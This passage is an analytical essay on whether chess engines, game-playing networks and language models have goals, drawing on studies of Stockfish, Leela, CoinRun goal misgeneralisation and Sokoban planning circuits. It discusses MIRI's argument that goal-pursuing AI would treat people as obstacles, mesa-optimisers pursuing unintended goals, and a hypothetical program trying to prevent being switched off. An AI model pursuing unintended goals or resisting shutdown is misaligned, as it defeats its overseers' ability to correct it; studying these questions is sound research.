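Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher, proposed a definition that doesn't mention actions. As Kenton and colleagues report it, something is an *optimising system* if it reliably heads for one of a few end states from a much wider range of starting points, even if something disturbs it on the way. A tree qualifies because it grows towards its full size from a seed or a sapling, and keeps growing after someone cuts off a branch. Billiard balls don't qualify, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest.

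This definition depends only on state breadth, so a ball in a bowl qualifies, as it did under Heylighen's similar proposal. So does a heated room with an ordinary thermostat, which returns to 20 degrees after someone opens a window. Flint meant the definition to cover more than agents with goals, so these examples don't refute it. They do show that it addresses a different question from what having a goal requires. Kenton and colleagues add that it doesn't specify which part of such a system is the agent and which is its surroundings.

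Flint's idea of *redirectability* is closer to what having a goal requires. A tiny change to a robot's memory can make it carry a vase to a different room, and the robot will handle obstacles on the new route as well as it did on the old one, whereas making a ball in a bowl settle somewhere else requires reshaping the bowl. The same difference separates Russell and Norvig's goal-based taxi from their reflex taxi. Kenton and colleagues doubt that redirectability can pick out the agent in a formal model, because changing almost any part of a system will change where it ends up.

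There is still no agreed definition, and the Dovetail research group's *Defining optimization* lists finding one among the group's core research problems. Some recent work avoids the question by starting with agents that are given a goal as an instruction. *General agents contain world models* (2025) describes such an agent by a limit on how often it fails compared with the best possible agent, and by how deeply nested its goals can be while that limit still holds. An agent must be able to achieve a range of goals to count as general in this sense, but a mouse that can only ever pursue cheese may still have a goal.

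## Chess programs

The dispute over breadth is sharpest for chess programs, because the best ones plan chess games better than any human but do nothing else.

### How a program picks a move

The chess program Stockfish works through its own legal moves, the opponent's legal replies to each, its own next moves, and so on. Wherever it stops looking ahead, a neural network scores the position. According to Stockfish's developers, a score of 0 means a win and a loss are equally likely and a draw is nearly certain, while 1.0 means a 50 per cent chance of winning. Stockfish then works backwards from these scores, assuming that the opponent always chooses the reply that is worst for Stockfish.

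Suppose Stockfish has only two moves. After the first, the opponent can choose between replies that score +2.0 and −0.5, and after the second, between replies that score +0.3 and +0.1. The opponent would choose −0.5 after the first move and +0.1 after the second, so Stockfish should play the second, although the first might turn out better against a careless opponent. A shortcut called *alpha-beta search* avoids much of the computation. Once Stockfish has calculated that the second move guarantees at least +0.1, it can reject the first as soon as it finds the reply worth −0.5, without checking the other reply. On the fastest computers, Stockfish 18 can search more than 500 million positions a second.

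DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how the same method works in Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source program. Leela's network gives each legal move a probability and predicts the result of the game. The search spends most of its time on moves that have high probabilities or lead to good predicted results, and Leela plays the move that the search has visited most. Training then adjusts the network to bring its probabilities closer to the search's choices and its predictions closer to the real results.

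A chess program can only pick legal moves, and when its king is in check, it may have only one. It would be strange to say that the program loses its goal for that turn and regains it on the next, so having a goal can't depend on how many actions are available at a given moment.

### A fixed end and changing plans

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects human extinction if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like today's methods. Part of its argument is that such an AI would pursue goals, and MIRI's *The Problem* uses the chess program Stockfish as an example of a machine that already does. Stockfish keeps trying to win whatever the opponent does, and it never goes easy out of fairness or mercy. But it is extremely flexible about how it wins. If the opponent blocks its plan, it changes the plan at once, and it prepares for obstacles that haven't appeared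 yet.

*The Problem* calls an AI's behaviour goal-oriented if the AI "persistently modifies the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome". It doesn't claim that Stockfish has humanlike desires or emotions. MIRI thinks that any AI able to finish long, difficult projects will behave in a goal-oriented way, because unexpected events keep disrupting plans. Such an AI would then treat people who got in its way as another obstacle.

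Stockfish meets James's criterion of a fixed end and a variable path. The sorting programs met it too, so a more useful test is whether Stockfish's moves depend on where they lead. Suppose its programmers changed the rules in the search so that stalemate, normally a draw, counted as a win for the side that forces it. Stockfish would play for stalemate whenever its search could find one. But a network trained under the old rules would still score other positions, and it would misjudge many of them until someone retrained it. So the search behaves like the planner in the maze, while the network is a frozen policy.

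Stockfish could work out each move from the current position without remembering any plan. A sceptic could object that it therefore doesn't really change its plan, but this doesn't matter much, because a traveller who asks for directions again at every corner still has the goal of reaching the station.

### What chess programs ignore

*Chess bots do not have goals* replies to *The Problem*. Its author lists things that a player trying to win might do but a chess program doesn't. If the opponent makes an illegal move, the program neither claims the game nor cheats in return. It doesn't try to frustrate human opponents or bait weak ones into mistakes, and it doesn't look for more games to win. The author argues that a larger network or longer training wouldn't change this, because training never rewarded such behaviour and any part of the network that considered the outside world would be wasted.

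The post's main argument is about *utility functions*, rules that score outcomes by how much an agent prefers them. Many utility functions favor the same legal moves but rank all other actions differently. One might value winning by any means, and another might value only winning positions on a digital board. Training a program on legal moves gives no reason to expect it to value winning by any means. Similarly, "reach the exit" and "reach the north-east corner" were indistinguishable in the eight-square maze because both goals favored the same moves.

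Two of the post's supporting points are weaker. The author finds it odd to say that a program is trying to win when, after training, it receives no reward for winning. But reward is a way of shaping a program, and a search for checkmate doesn't need further reward for finding it. The planner in the maze never got a reward either. The author also writes that the program doesn't know that successive boards come from the same game. That isn't true of every program, since Leela's network normally receives earlier positions along with the current one, as Cruz (2025) notes in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*.

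The point about events off the board is right, and a tournament in November 2025 provided a small example. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 19 strong players taking on Leela, which began most games without one of its rooks. One player was about to force a draw when he accidentally entered the wrong move on the computer. The organisers recorded a draw anyway. A human opponent who wanted to win might have complained, but Leela could not complain or even learn what the organisers had decided.

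### Baiting weaker players

The point about weak opponents no longer holds for every program. A program that assumes perfect replies has little reason to set traps, because a perfect opponent would avoid them. This assumption is a serious handicap when the program starts the game a piece down, because it then has a realistic chance only if the opponent makes mistakes.

Leela's developers have tried two remedies. One is a setting called *contempt*. *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (Leela Chess Zero, 2023) recommends setting it to the difference between the two players' ratings. The other is a network trained on games in which Leela started without a knight and played an engine that imitated strong humans (Marcogio9, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, 2024). In an unofficial 18-game match, the network played without a knight against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman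 and won 14 games, drew two and lost two.

In Jerusalem, Leela won 18 of the 31 games that it started without a rook, drew eight and lost five. It mostly won by keeping the position so complicated that its opponents eventually missed something. The special network chooses from the same legal moves as an ordinary one, but its training has in effect given it a different expectation about how the opponent will play. So when ordinary programs fail to set traps, the likely reason is a wrong assumption about the opponent rather than a shortage of possible actions, and the failure needn't mean that they have no goal.

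Even the special network doesn't adjust to its opponent. It plays as if everyone were strong enough to score 50 per cent against it, so it often allows an early draw by repetition if the opening goes badly. Weaker players accept the draw, while stronger ones play on and often lose.

These experiments also showed a limit on state breadth. When the developers first took pieces away from ordinary Leela networks, play quickly got worse, especially when bishops were missing. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), the network seemed to "hallucinate them back into existence", and ignored pawn weaknesses that the bishops would normally have covered. The network seems to have still been trying to win, but with an inaccurate representation of the position.

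### Why a chess program is harmless

In the comments under *Chess bots do not have goals*, one commenter pointed out that *The Problem* predicts that a superintelligent AI would be as relentless in the real world as Stockfish is on the board, not that Stockfish itself will become dangerous. The post's author suspected that many people believe even a chess program would become dangerous with enough optimisation. A MIRI employee who had worked on *The Problem* replied that they had never heard anyone say this.

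Something close to it appears in older writing, at least as critics read it. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) summarises a paper by Stephen Omohundro as arguing that if a computer's goal is to win at chess, anything that stands in its way will be under threat, including people.

The MIRI employee thinks chess systems are safe because they have a very small action space, "not because they aren't pursuing goals". People can check a short list of possible outputs in advance, but they can't check everything a general system might do. The employee thinks this is one reason it is hard to make general systems safe.

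The author at first accepted this explanation but later doubted it. The author argued that although a language model can produce an enormous range of outputs, training it to play good chess wouldn't make it want to win, because the training would reward only good moves. On this view, the narrowness of the training matters rather than the number of possible outputs. Experiments in which language models play chess with access to the computer running the game are relevant to this claim. Another commenter suggested that AlphaGo's network is too small to hold a complex picture of the world.

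Both explanations are incomplete. A small action space makes a system easy to check, but the check may show that the system is dangerous. A program that can only open a dam or keep it shut has fewer options than Stockfish, yet it could flood a town. Chess moves are harmless because a move on a digital board only changes the position. Nobody needs to list every possible game, which would be impossible, because the worst any sequence of these moves can do is beat the opponent.

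Narrow training may explain why a system has a goal of limited scope, but that is different from having none.

### Productive desires

In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, Jebari and Lundborg accept that AlphaZero has a desire but think it is a very limited one. They define desiring something as being disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. They call a desire *productive* to the extent that it can direct behaviour in diverse situations. A rabbit's desire to satisfy its hunger is productive because it produces a new desire to eat salad when the rabbit believes there is some nearby.

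On one view, AlphaZero desires to arrange the pieces on a digital board into a winning position according to the rules, not to win chess matches. If it desired to win matches and had suitable beliefs about the world, it would try to persuade people to play against it.

Jebari and Lundborg measure diversity by how much a typical situation differs from the one most like it, not by how many situations there are. Most chess positions closely resemble another position, so AlphaZero's desire is less productive than a rabbit's desire for food, even though chess has far more positions than a rabbit will ever have meals. Productivity is therefore close to scope, and an agent can have a great deal of state breadth without it.

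They use this to argue that AlphaZero could not turn into a general agent simply by becoming more intelligent. From its desire for a winning position, it can derive a desire to move a pawn from d2 to d3, but it can't derive a broader desire from a narrower one. Learning more about the world would improve its beliefs without giving it a broader goal. They are arguing against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that agency could emerge spontaneously in a powerful search process.

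Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised several objections, one of which is that the argument fails to distinguish two ways of acquiring desires. An agent can derive a new desire from an old one, but training can also change the agent itself. A network that starts with random settings has no desires, and after training on the video game StarCraft it has a desire to win at StarCraft. If new desires could come only from old ones, no AI could ever acquire a first desire. Jebari and Lundborg allow for outside influences, such as programmers and natural selection, but their conclusion then depends on whether the training process counts as part of the agent, which Ngo thinks is an arbitrary choice. The evolutionary search that Bostrom had in mind is also a training process of this sort.

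Ngo also thinks that Jebari and Lundborg attribute desires too freely. They say that a thermostat desires to switch on the air conditioning when its thermometer passes a certain reading, and that a robot vacuum cleaner desires to turn at a random angle when it bumps into something. Ngo objects that such "desires" only restate the instructions, and that by this standard a rock could desire to behave like a rock. He would instead say that people designed the vacuum cleaner to clean rooms, without attributing desires to it.

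This seems right about the vacuum cleaner, but AlphaZero is different. An observer can predict what the vacuum cleaner will do from the rule "It turns when it bumps into something", but no short list of instructions would let an observer predict which move AlphaZero will choose in a new position. Describing AlphaZero as desiring a winning position captures what its moves have in common. AlphaZero also fits Jebari and Lundborg's definition of desire better than their thermostat does, because it chooses a move for its expected result and would choose another if that expected result were different.

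### Flexibility without scale

In his own account of agency, Ngo lists six traits, each of which comes in degrees:

- *Self-awareness*: the system understands that it is part of the world and affects it.
- *Planning*: it considers many possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones.
- *Consequentialism*: it chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes.
- *Scale*: its choices are sensitive to effects that are far away or far in the future.
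- *Coherence*: it is internally united behind the plan it judges best.
- *Flexibility*: it adapts its plans as circumstances change.

Stockfish would do well on planning, consequentialism, coherence and flexibility, though only within a game. It has no self-awareness, and its scale is limited to a single game.

Ngo separates scale from flexibility because he wants to know which AIs would seek power. Money, computing resources and continued existence are useful for many goals, but an agent will pursue them for that reason only if its goals are large enough to benefit and it recognises that they would help. A system can be very adaptable and still have no goals beyond the next hour. Conversely, in a group of AIs that makes ambitious plans together, one member might be able to carry out its part of a plan but not revise the plan when something goes wrong. If one term covered both traits, "not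 goal-directed" could mean either that a system has only small goals or that it can't adapt, and these call for different precautions.

The dispute over Stockfish illustrates the confusion. *The Problem* mostly describes flexibility, and the forum post mostly describes a lack of scale, so both descriptions can be true. Ngo is cautious about game-playing programs. He thinks AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft, probably does well at its design objective without understanding that objective. But AlphaStar's network picks actions without the explicit search that Stockfish and AlphaZero use, and some philosophers think this difference matters.

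### Acting for reasons

Patrick Butlin argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023) that artificial systems trained by reinforcement learning can meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency. Those that also use a model of their environment to search forward can do something that one may reasonably call acting for reasons. The thought is that such a system represents facts that count in favour of an action, given its goal, and acts on them. AlphaZero, which uses the rules of chess as its model, seems to qualify. If its search finds that giving up a rook leads to checkmate three moves later, that fact counts in favour of giving up the rook and helps explain why AlphaZero does it.

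Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, thinks this standard for acting for reasons is too low. He suggests that acting for reasons in the full sense may require beliefs that the system can examine and then endorse or reject. Chess programs have no such beliefs. Dung places what Butlin describes at the higher of two levels of goal-directedness, where a system weighs the outcomes of its actions, as a rat that passes the devaluation test seems to do.

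The lower level requires only that a system aims for certain states, in Dennett's predictive sense, in many kinds of situation and maintains them despite disturbances. A pocket calculator doesn't qualify because it doesn't keep seeking any state. Dung lists the chess engine as a minimal example and says we can sometimes understand a chess program better by attributing goals to it, such as "capture the opponent's queen".

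A program that searches seems to do better than this. Suppose the opponent leaves a queen unprotected, but taking it would allow checkmate in two moves. A good program leaves the queen alone. It takes queens only when that helps it win, which suggests that capturing the queen is a means and winning is the end. This is close to a devaluation test, and Stockfish and AlphaZero would both pass it easily. They seem to fit Dung's description of the higher level, even though they can't reflect on their reasons.

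### Looking ahead without a search

Leela's network can choose a move from a single position without searching ahead, and it still plays well enough for a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. If a program must search ahead to have a goal, the network on its own might seem to have none. One possible explanation for its strength is that it has learned a vast collection of habits, such as favoring moves that attack two pieces at once.

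In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that habits aren't the whole explanation. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network could solve and a weaker version of it could not. In one, White gives up a knight, a pawn takes it, and White's rook delivers checkmate. The network handles each of the 64 squares separately, so the researchers could replace what it had computed for one square with what it computed for a slightly altered board. Doing this to the square where the rook would land two moves later often damaged the network's choice of the *first* move. On average, the effect was large enough to cut the probability of the right move from 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Altering most other squares had much less effect.

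They also found a component that often passes information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, cutting this single link, one of about 1.5 million, was enough to lower the right move's probability from 50 per cent to 18 per cent or less. A simple program that read the network's internal activity could name the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy. (These figures count each side's move as one turn.)

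Cruz looked for later moves in the same network and found traces of the fifth and even the seventh, although the evidence for the seventh was weak and the results depended heavily on the type of position. In puzzles with two good lines of play, disrupting the squares that belonged to one line often led the network to choose the other. So even a network that doesn't search can have something like James's second route.

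Looking ahead doesn't always determine the network's move, however. Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 puzzles in which the network ranked the right move first at some intermediate stage but not at the end. The look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles, but the network went on to rank a safer move higher, even though in 97 per cent of cases it predicted a better result from the right move. When the researchers weakened its tendency to guard against the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles. Leela's full search also finds the right moves if it has enough time.

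Köhler's dog knew the way round the fence but stayed at the wire when the food was close. The network's failure is similar, since both followed a strong tendency that usually works instead of taking a better route that was available. The network's look-ahead is some evidence that it chooses moves because of where they lead, but what it has learned about where they lead is fixed, as with any frozen policy.

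### Winning, or checkmate in this game

Much of the argument about chess programs depends on which goal people have in mind. The goals "win at chess" and "reach checkmate by legal moves in this game" lead to the same predictions about most of a program's moves, but to different predictions about its other behavior.

| Situation | If the goal is to win at chess by any means | If the goal is checkmate by legal moves in this game | What the program does |
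|---|---|---|---|
| The opponent blocks an attack | Finds another plan | Finds another plan | Finds another plan |
| The opponent makes an illegal move | Objects or claims the game | Has no reason to object | Doesn't object |
| The opponent is weak | Sets traps | Sets traps if it expects mistakes | Leela's special network sets traps, but ordinary programs assume good replies |
| The game ends | Looks for another opponent | Stops | Stops |
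| Someone is about to switch off the computer | Tries to prevent it | Has no legal move that would help | Carries on calculating |

The narrower goal fits better, though "get the best result available by legal moves in this game" would be more accurate, since programs prefer a draw to a loss. That description is nearly as simple as "win", and *Chess bots do not have goals* calls a system goal-oriented if its utility function has a simple description. By that definition, a chess program has a goal. The paper partly concedes this when it says that the program isn't really goal-oriented, "or at least the goal is very different from plain 'winning'".

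A defender of breadth could object that if we may narrow a goal until it fits, then everything has goals, including the walker with the stored list, whose goal would be to go north, north, east and east. But limiting where a goal applies is different from writing the means into it. "Reach checkmate by legal moves in this game" limits the setting but leaves the moves open, so if we attribute that goal to the program, we can still predict that it will find a new plan when the old one fails. "Go north, north, east and east" specifies every step, so when the wall moves, we can use it to predict only that the walker will get stuck.

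Choosing the narrower goal therefore settles whether a chess program has a goal, but not what it shows about other AI systems. The MIRI employee recalled that *The Problem* used chess partly to answer people who think AIs will never pursue a goal steadily over a long time. A goal confined to one game is enough to answer them, but it doesn't show that a more capable AI would have goals about the wider world, and the forum post is right to ask for a separate argument for that.

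Chess programs can't supply that argument, because they never meet a situation in which the broader and narrower goals would lead them to act differently. Stockfish has no input that could represent an illegal move as an offence or a power switch as a threat, and no way to respond to either. Asking what it would do if it had these abilities is asking about a different program, with other inputs, other outputs and probably other training. But some game-playing networks act in simulated worlds that experimenters can rearrange so that two goals that led to the same actions throughout training would lead to different ones.

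## Game-playing networks in altered levels

Researchers can test trained networks much as they test animals. They can move a coin in a video game as easily as Köhler moved a banana, and leave the rest of the game unchanged. How a network was trained matters, because one common method looks likely to produce only habits.

### Stored values and looking ahead

A *model-based* program predicts what its actions will lead to and uses those predictions to choose an action. A *model-free* program instead learns from experience how much reward tends to follow each action in each situation, or simply which action to take. The forum post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* discusses a passage from Sutton and Barto's standard reinforcement learning textbook that compares model-free learning to habit and model-based learning to goal-directed behaviour.

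A small example shows how outcome devaluation would affect model-free and model-based rats. A simulated rat starts at a fork. The left corridor leads to a lever that produces food, worth 10 to the rat, and the right to a lever that produces water, worth 6. After training, a model-free rat has stored the number 10 for going left and for pressing the food lever, and 6 for going right and for pressing the water lever. A model-based rat has stored where the corridors lead, what the levers produce, and what food and water are worth.

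The experimenter now makes the food worthless to both rats, somewhere outside the maze. The model-based rat works out that left leads to something worth 0 and right to something worth 6, so it goes right on its next trip. The model-free rat still has a 10 stored for going left. It can correct this only by running the maze, and after each step it moves the number for that step halfway towards what it found:

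new value = old value + ½ × (what it found − old value)

The agent receives the reward after pressing a lever, but after choosing a corridor it looks up the number it has stored for the lever at the end.

| Trip | Value of going left | Value of pressing the food lever | Value of going right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 6 | Left |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 6 | Left |
| 3 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 6 | Left |
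| 4 | 5 | 1.25 | 6 | Right |

The model-free rat makes three useless trips. Only its first choice matches the test on real rats, because they never get the spoiled food during that test.

A change to the maze can cause more lasting trouble. If the experimenter swaps the two levers but food keeps its value, each trip to the left now brings water. The number for going left falls from 10 to 8, then 7, then 6.5, approaching 6 but never going below it. The number for going right is still 6, so a model-free rat that always picks the higher number will keep going left forever, even though the better lever is now on the right. A single random trip to the right would correct this. A model-based rat that knew about the swap would go right without needing that random trip.

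But the comparison with habit has limits. A commenter on the post pointed out that AlphaStar and other powerful model-free systems still seem fairly goal-directed, and suggested that there is a smooth spectrum between habitual and goal-directed behavior. "Model-free" describes how a program learned, and a large network could in principle learn to make predictions because they help it earn reward.

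A program also doesn't need a model to cope with new layouts. The same commenter mentioned a program that gets out of simple mazes by always following the wall on its right. It could handle a moved wall. But if someone moved the exit, it would follow the same path until it happened to reach the exit, so its success is poor evidence that it acts in order to get out.

### A paddle a few pixels higher

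In the video game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, trained a model-free network called A3C on 200,000 frames of the standard game, then tested it on altered versions without further training. They compared it with their own model-based system, the Schema Network, which they had trained on 100,000 frames of a smaller version of the game.

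| Change to the game | A3C, given the picture | A3C, also given object labels | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Target that moves when hit | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls to keep in the air, no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

The Schema Network scored 36.3 on the standard game, so raising the paddle did not lower its score. It learns small rules of cause and effect, such as what happens when a ball hits a brick. It chooses actions by picking the earliest reward that seems within reach and working backwards to the moves that would produce it. The rules are the same wherever the paddle is, so the network can work out new moves immediately.

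Kansky and colleagues conclude that A3C had not learned that its actions control the paddle and that the paddle controls the ball. This is plausible, but they give no score for A3C on the standard game, so we can't tell how far its score fell. Its scores also varied widely from one game to the next, even though the averages include only the best two of five training attempts.

You also can't tell from a low score whether a network has lost its skill or is using it for something else. In another of their experiments, hitting bricks of six colours earned a point and hitting bricks of two other colours lost one. The colours were mixed at random during training, but in the test all the good bricks were on one side. The Schema Network aimed for the good side when it could, while A3C showed no preference. A3C may not have distinguished good bricks from bad ones, or it may not have aimed well enough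 for a preference to show.

### A coin in the wrong place

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used a game in which these two failures look different. In CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for touching a coin. The researchers trained a network on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall, and then put the coin in random places. The network usually ran and jumped to the far right as competently as before, and generally ignored the coin. If it had lost its skill, it would have died or got stuck.

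They call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The skill carries over to the new levels, but it serves a different goal from the one the reward was for. They compare it to evolution, which selected people for having descendants but left them caring more about things like food and love.

The number of coins a network collects may not show whether it is pursuing them. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a later experiment in which a network with the same kind of training got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels. But a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, because a player that heads right will often run into the coin by accident. The network's small advantage could easily come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

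A player that always ends up at the far right might be trying to reach the wall there. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The network reached it 114 times and went straight through every time. But the part of the system that had learned to predict rewards predicted the most reward just before the wall, so it and the part that chose moves had learned different substitutes for the coin.

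"Keep moving right" is hardly more of a goal than "go north, north, east and east", although it leaves open when to jump. Another of their experiments gives better evidence of a goal. A simulated mouse learned to find cheese in randomly generated mazes, always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. The route to the corner often leads away from it at first, so a preference for one direction would not have been enough to reach it. The mouse's behaviour resolved the old ambiguity between "reach the exit" and "reach the north-east corner" in favour of the corner.

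A third game comes close to a devaluation test. The player collects keys, each of which opens one chest, and only opening chests earns a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test reversed this ratio, so half the keys were useless. The network still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it had. If it had been collecting keys as a means of opening chests, it should have stopped when it had enough.

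Langosco and colleagues also applied the agent-or-device test of Orseau and colleagues to routes they had constructed on a grid, all using the same four moves. For routes that led efficiently to the goal's *old* position, the probability that an agent produced them was above 0.999, as it was for routes to the goal's actual position. For routes that wandered at random from an unfamiliar starting point, it was 0.07. By this test, a player that reliably goes to the wrong place has a goal, though not the one its trainers intended.

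More varied training largely prevents the problem. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the network much more likely to go for it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate study by Shah and colleagues, reports that networks could find coins anywhere after training in which the coin's position varied only within the last fifth of each level.

### Detours, hidden food and tools

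The Animal-AI environment is a simulated arena, with ramps, tunnels, movable blocks and transparent walls, where researchers can give programs many tests designed for animals. The player controls a small sphere and tries to reach coloured balls that stand in for food. For a competition in 2019, researchers rebuilt 300 tests in the arena, almost all from studies of animals. Competitors knew which objects might appear but couldn't see the tests beforehand, so they couldn't train their programs on those tests.

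Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, gave 40 of these tests to 52 children aged six to ten and compared them with 30 of the programs. The children and the programs were about equally good at simply finding their way to food. On detours and tests with hidden food, the children did significantly better than the programs, including the competition's two best. Both groups did poorly with tools. Voudouris and colleagues point out that children don't reliably bend a wire into a hook without help until they are eight to ten. But a seven-year-old who can't yet make the hook can clearly still want what is in the bucket.

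Language models did badly at first. In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) gave the same 40 tests to three leading models of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models solved some of the easiest tests but few of the harder ones. They never beat the ten best competition programs, and the children did better than the models at every level of difficulty.

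The comparison put the models at a disadvantage. A child could react at every moment, but a model had to write a short script, such as "turn 180 degrees", and saw only one picture after the script had run, so it could turn past food on its right without seeing it. It also had at most 30 scripts for each test. Models often lined up with the food and just missed it, which suggests poor control rather than the lack of a goal.

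Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2025), in *The Animal-AI Environment*, later ran newer trained agents on all 900 versions of the tests. One of these agents, Dreamer-v3, learns a model of its world. They still described some experiments possible in the arena as too difficult for the best systems.

Comparing results from simulated worlds with results from real animals also requires care. *CheeseBench* (2026), which adapts rodent experiments for language models, turns a rat's swim across a pool into steps on a grid. Its rodent figures are rough estimates from published learning curves.

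By October 2026, some language models could manage a detour easily. *Mine Odyssey* (2026) describes two models that entered a simulated White House by the same doorway and found a passage blocked. Astra looked around, went back towards another doorway, and followed the hallway round the wall to the Queen's Bedroom in 2.4 minutes. DeepSeek recognised that the passage was blocked, but spent 142.7 minutes going in and out of the nearby rooms until it ran out of steps.

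This is only one example, but the models also differed widely in the broader figures. Astra spent 2.7 per cent of its turns in long stays around one spot, while Gemini spent 51.7 per cent, often checking maps and menus without moving on. DeepSeek kept trying to get through, much like Köhler's hens at the wire.

### Plans inside a box-pushing network

None of these tests examines the network's internal workings. Two groups of researchers have looked inside networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can move up, down, left or right, and can push a box but never pull it. Pushing a box into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so it helps to think ahead. The networks learned by model-free training, yet they play as if they plan, and they solve more puzzles when they are made to stand still for a few steps first.

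In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to predict, from a network's internal activity, whether it would later push a box off each square of the board, and in which direction. Together, the predictions formed connected routes that grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they met. The routes became more accurate when the network had extra time.

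The network also revised its routes before acting on them. In one puzzle, the short route for a box led down a corridor, where the box would have cut the player off from another box and its target. The network first planned this route, then replaced it with a longer one.

These routes might have been a by-product of the network's choices, so Bush and colleagues tested whether changing them would change what the network did. They built 200 puzzles with a short path and a long path to the boxes. The network normally took the short path. They then altered its internal activity to represent the squares on the short path as ones the player would never step on, and the first square of the long path as one the player would. The network took the long path and solved the puzzle in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on which of its three layers they altered. Random alterations of similar strength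 had the same effect in about 30 per cent of cases.

In another 200 puzzles, the researchers changed the planned route of a box instead, and succeeded in 56 to 81 per cent of cases. An attempt counted as a success only if the network still solved the puzzle, so each success changed the means without changing the goal.

Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network could find a detour. After its first move, they added a wall across the route it had planned for a box, and in their examples it formed a new route around the wall. When they instead removed a wall to open a better route, the network sometimes switched and sometimes kept its old plan. Thorndike's well-practised chickens similarly ignored a shortcut. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network treats some plans as finished and stops searching. They chose these examples by hand and don't report how often each outcome occurred.

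Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how this happens in a similar network. They found 59 sets of internal values, which they call *path channels*, that mostly record where a box or the player will go next. When they repeatedly erased what these channels carried over from earlier moves, the share of puzzles the network solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to 37 non-path channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, compared with 41.3 per cent for 37 randomly chosen path channels.

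The network extends a route one square at a time in the direction of travel, and turns when it can't go straight. A wall produces a negative value, which spreads back along the route and erases the last few steps, leaving room for another route to grow. If two routes are possible, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains. To extend a route correctly, the network must in effect represent where a push will move a box, so it has learned part of a model of the game without being given one.

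Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a *mesa-optimiser*, a trained system that pursues a goal of its own by reasoning internally. They also found that this goal differs slightly from what the training rewarded. Each move slightly reduces the player's reward, but the path channels don't represent route length. The network usually takes the shorter route only because that route connects box and target sooner, and the researchers were able to exploit this to make it take the longer one.

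This is strong evidence that a model-free network can choose actions because of where they lead. But like any frozen policy, it can't update what it has learned about pushing. It can see a new wall and plan round it, but if a push began to move boxes two squares instead of one, it would presumably still plan for one.

### The same controls, different behaviour

A lack of actions can't explain why these players adapted in some cases and not in others, because the available actions were the same in each comparison. The Schema Network and A3C moved the same paddle. CoinRun networks had the same controls whether or not they had seen a few misplaced coins in training. The Sokoban network had the same four moves when it went around a new wall and when it ignored a new shortcut.

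Varied training helps determine which goal a network acquires, but a network doesn't need variety to have a goal. The CoinRun networks that went for the coin had trained on more varied levels, so someone who thinks goals require breadth could argue that they require a breadth of states rather than actions. But once training is over, a network that goes for the coin does so even if it only ever plays one more level. The mouse that went to the corner of every new maze also seems to have had a goal, although the cheese had never moved during its training.

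The Sokoban network is a more extreme case. Bush and colleagues showed it boards with boxes and targets but no player, so nothing it did could have any effect. It still formed routes from the boxes to the targets, although on some boards it later lost them. It is reasonable to regard these routes as plans that the network had no way to carry out, because on ordinary boards the same routes guide its moves and change when a wall blocks them. The boards without a player would not be enough to show this, since the boxes and targets could simply be triggering the routes, as a signal for food makes a dog salivate.

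## Language models in conversation and in small test worlds

A language model writes by choosing one *token* (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has that many possible actions at each step, compared with about 35 for a chess player, and can produce 10<sup>50</sup> different ten-token replies. If having a goal depended on the number of possible actions, a language model would be the clearest example of a machine with a goal.

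But a photocopier can also produce any text, by copying whatever page it is given. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss the idea that language models are cultural technologies of the same kind, which pass on what people have written and create nothing new. One objection is that language models write sentences nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald answer that a new sentence may still inherit its meaning from the human text behind it, though they then raise a separate challenge to the idea. Whichever side is right, the answer depends on why a model writes one text rather than another, not on how many texts it could write, since a program that picked tokens at random could write just as many.

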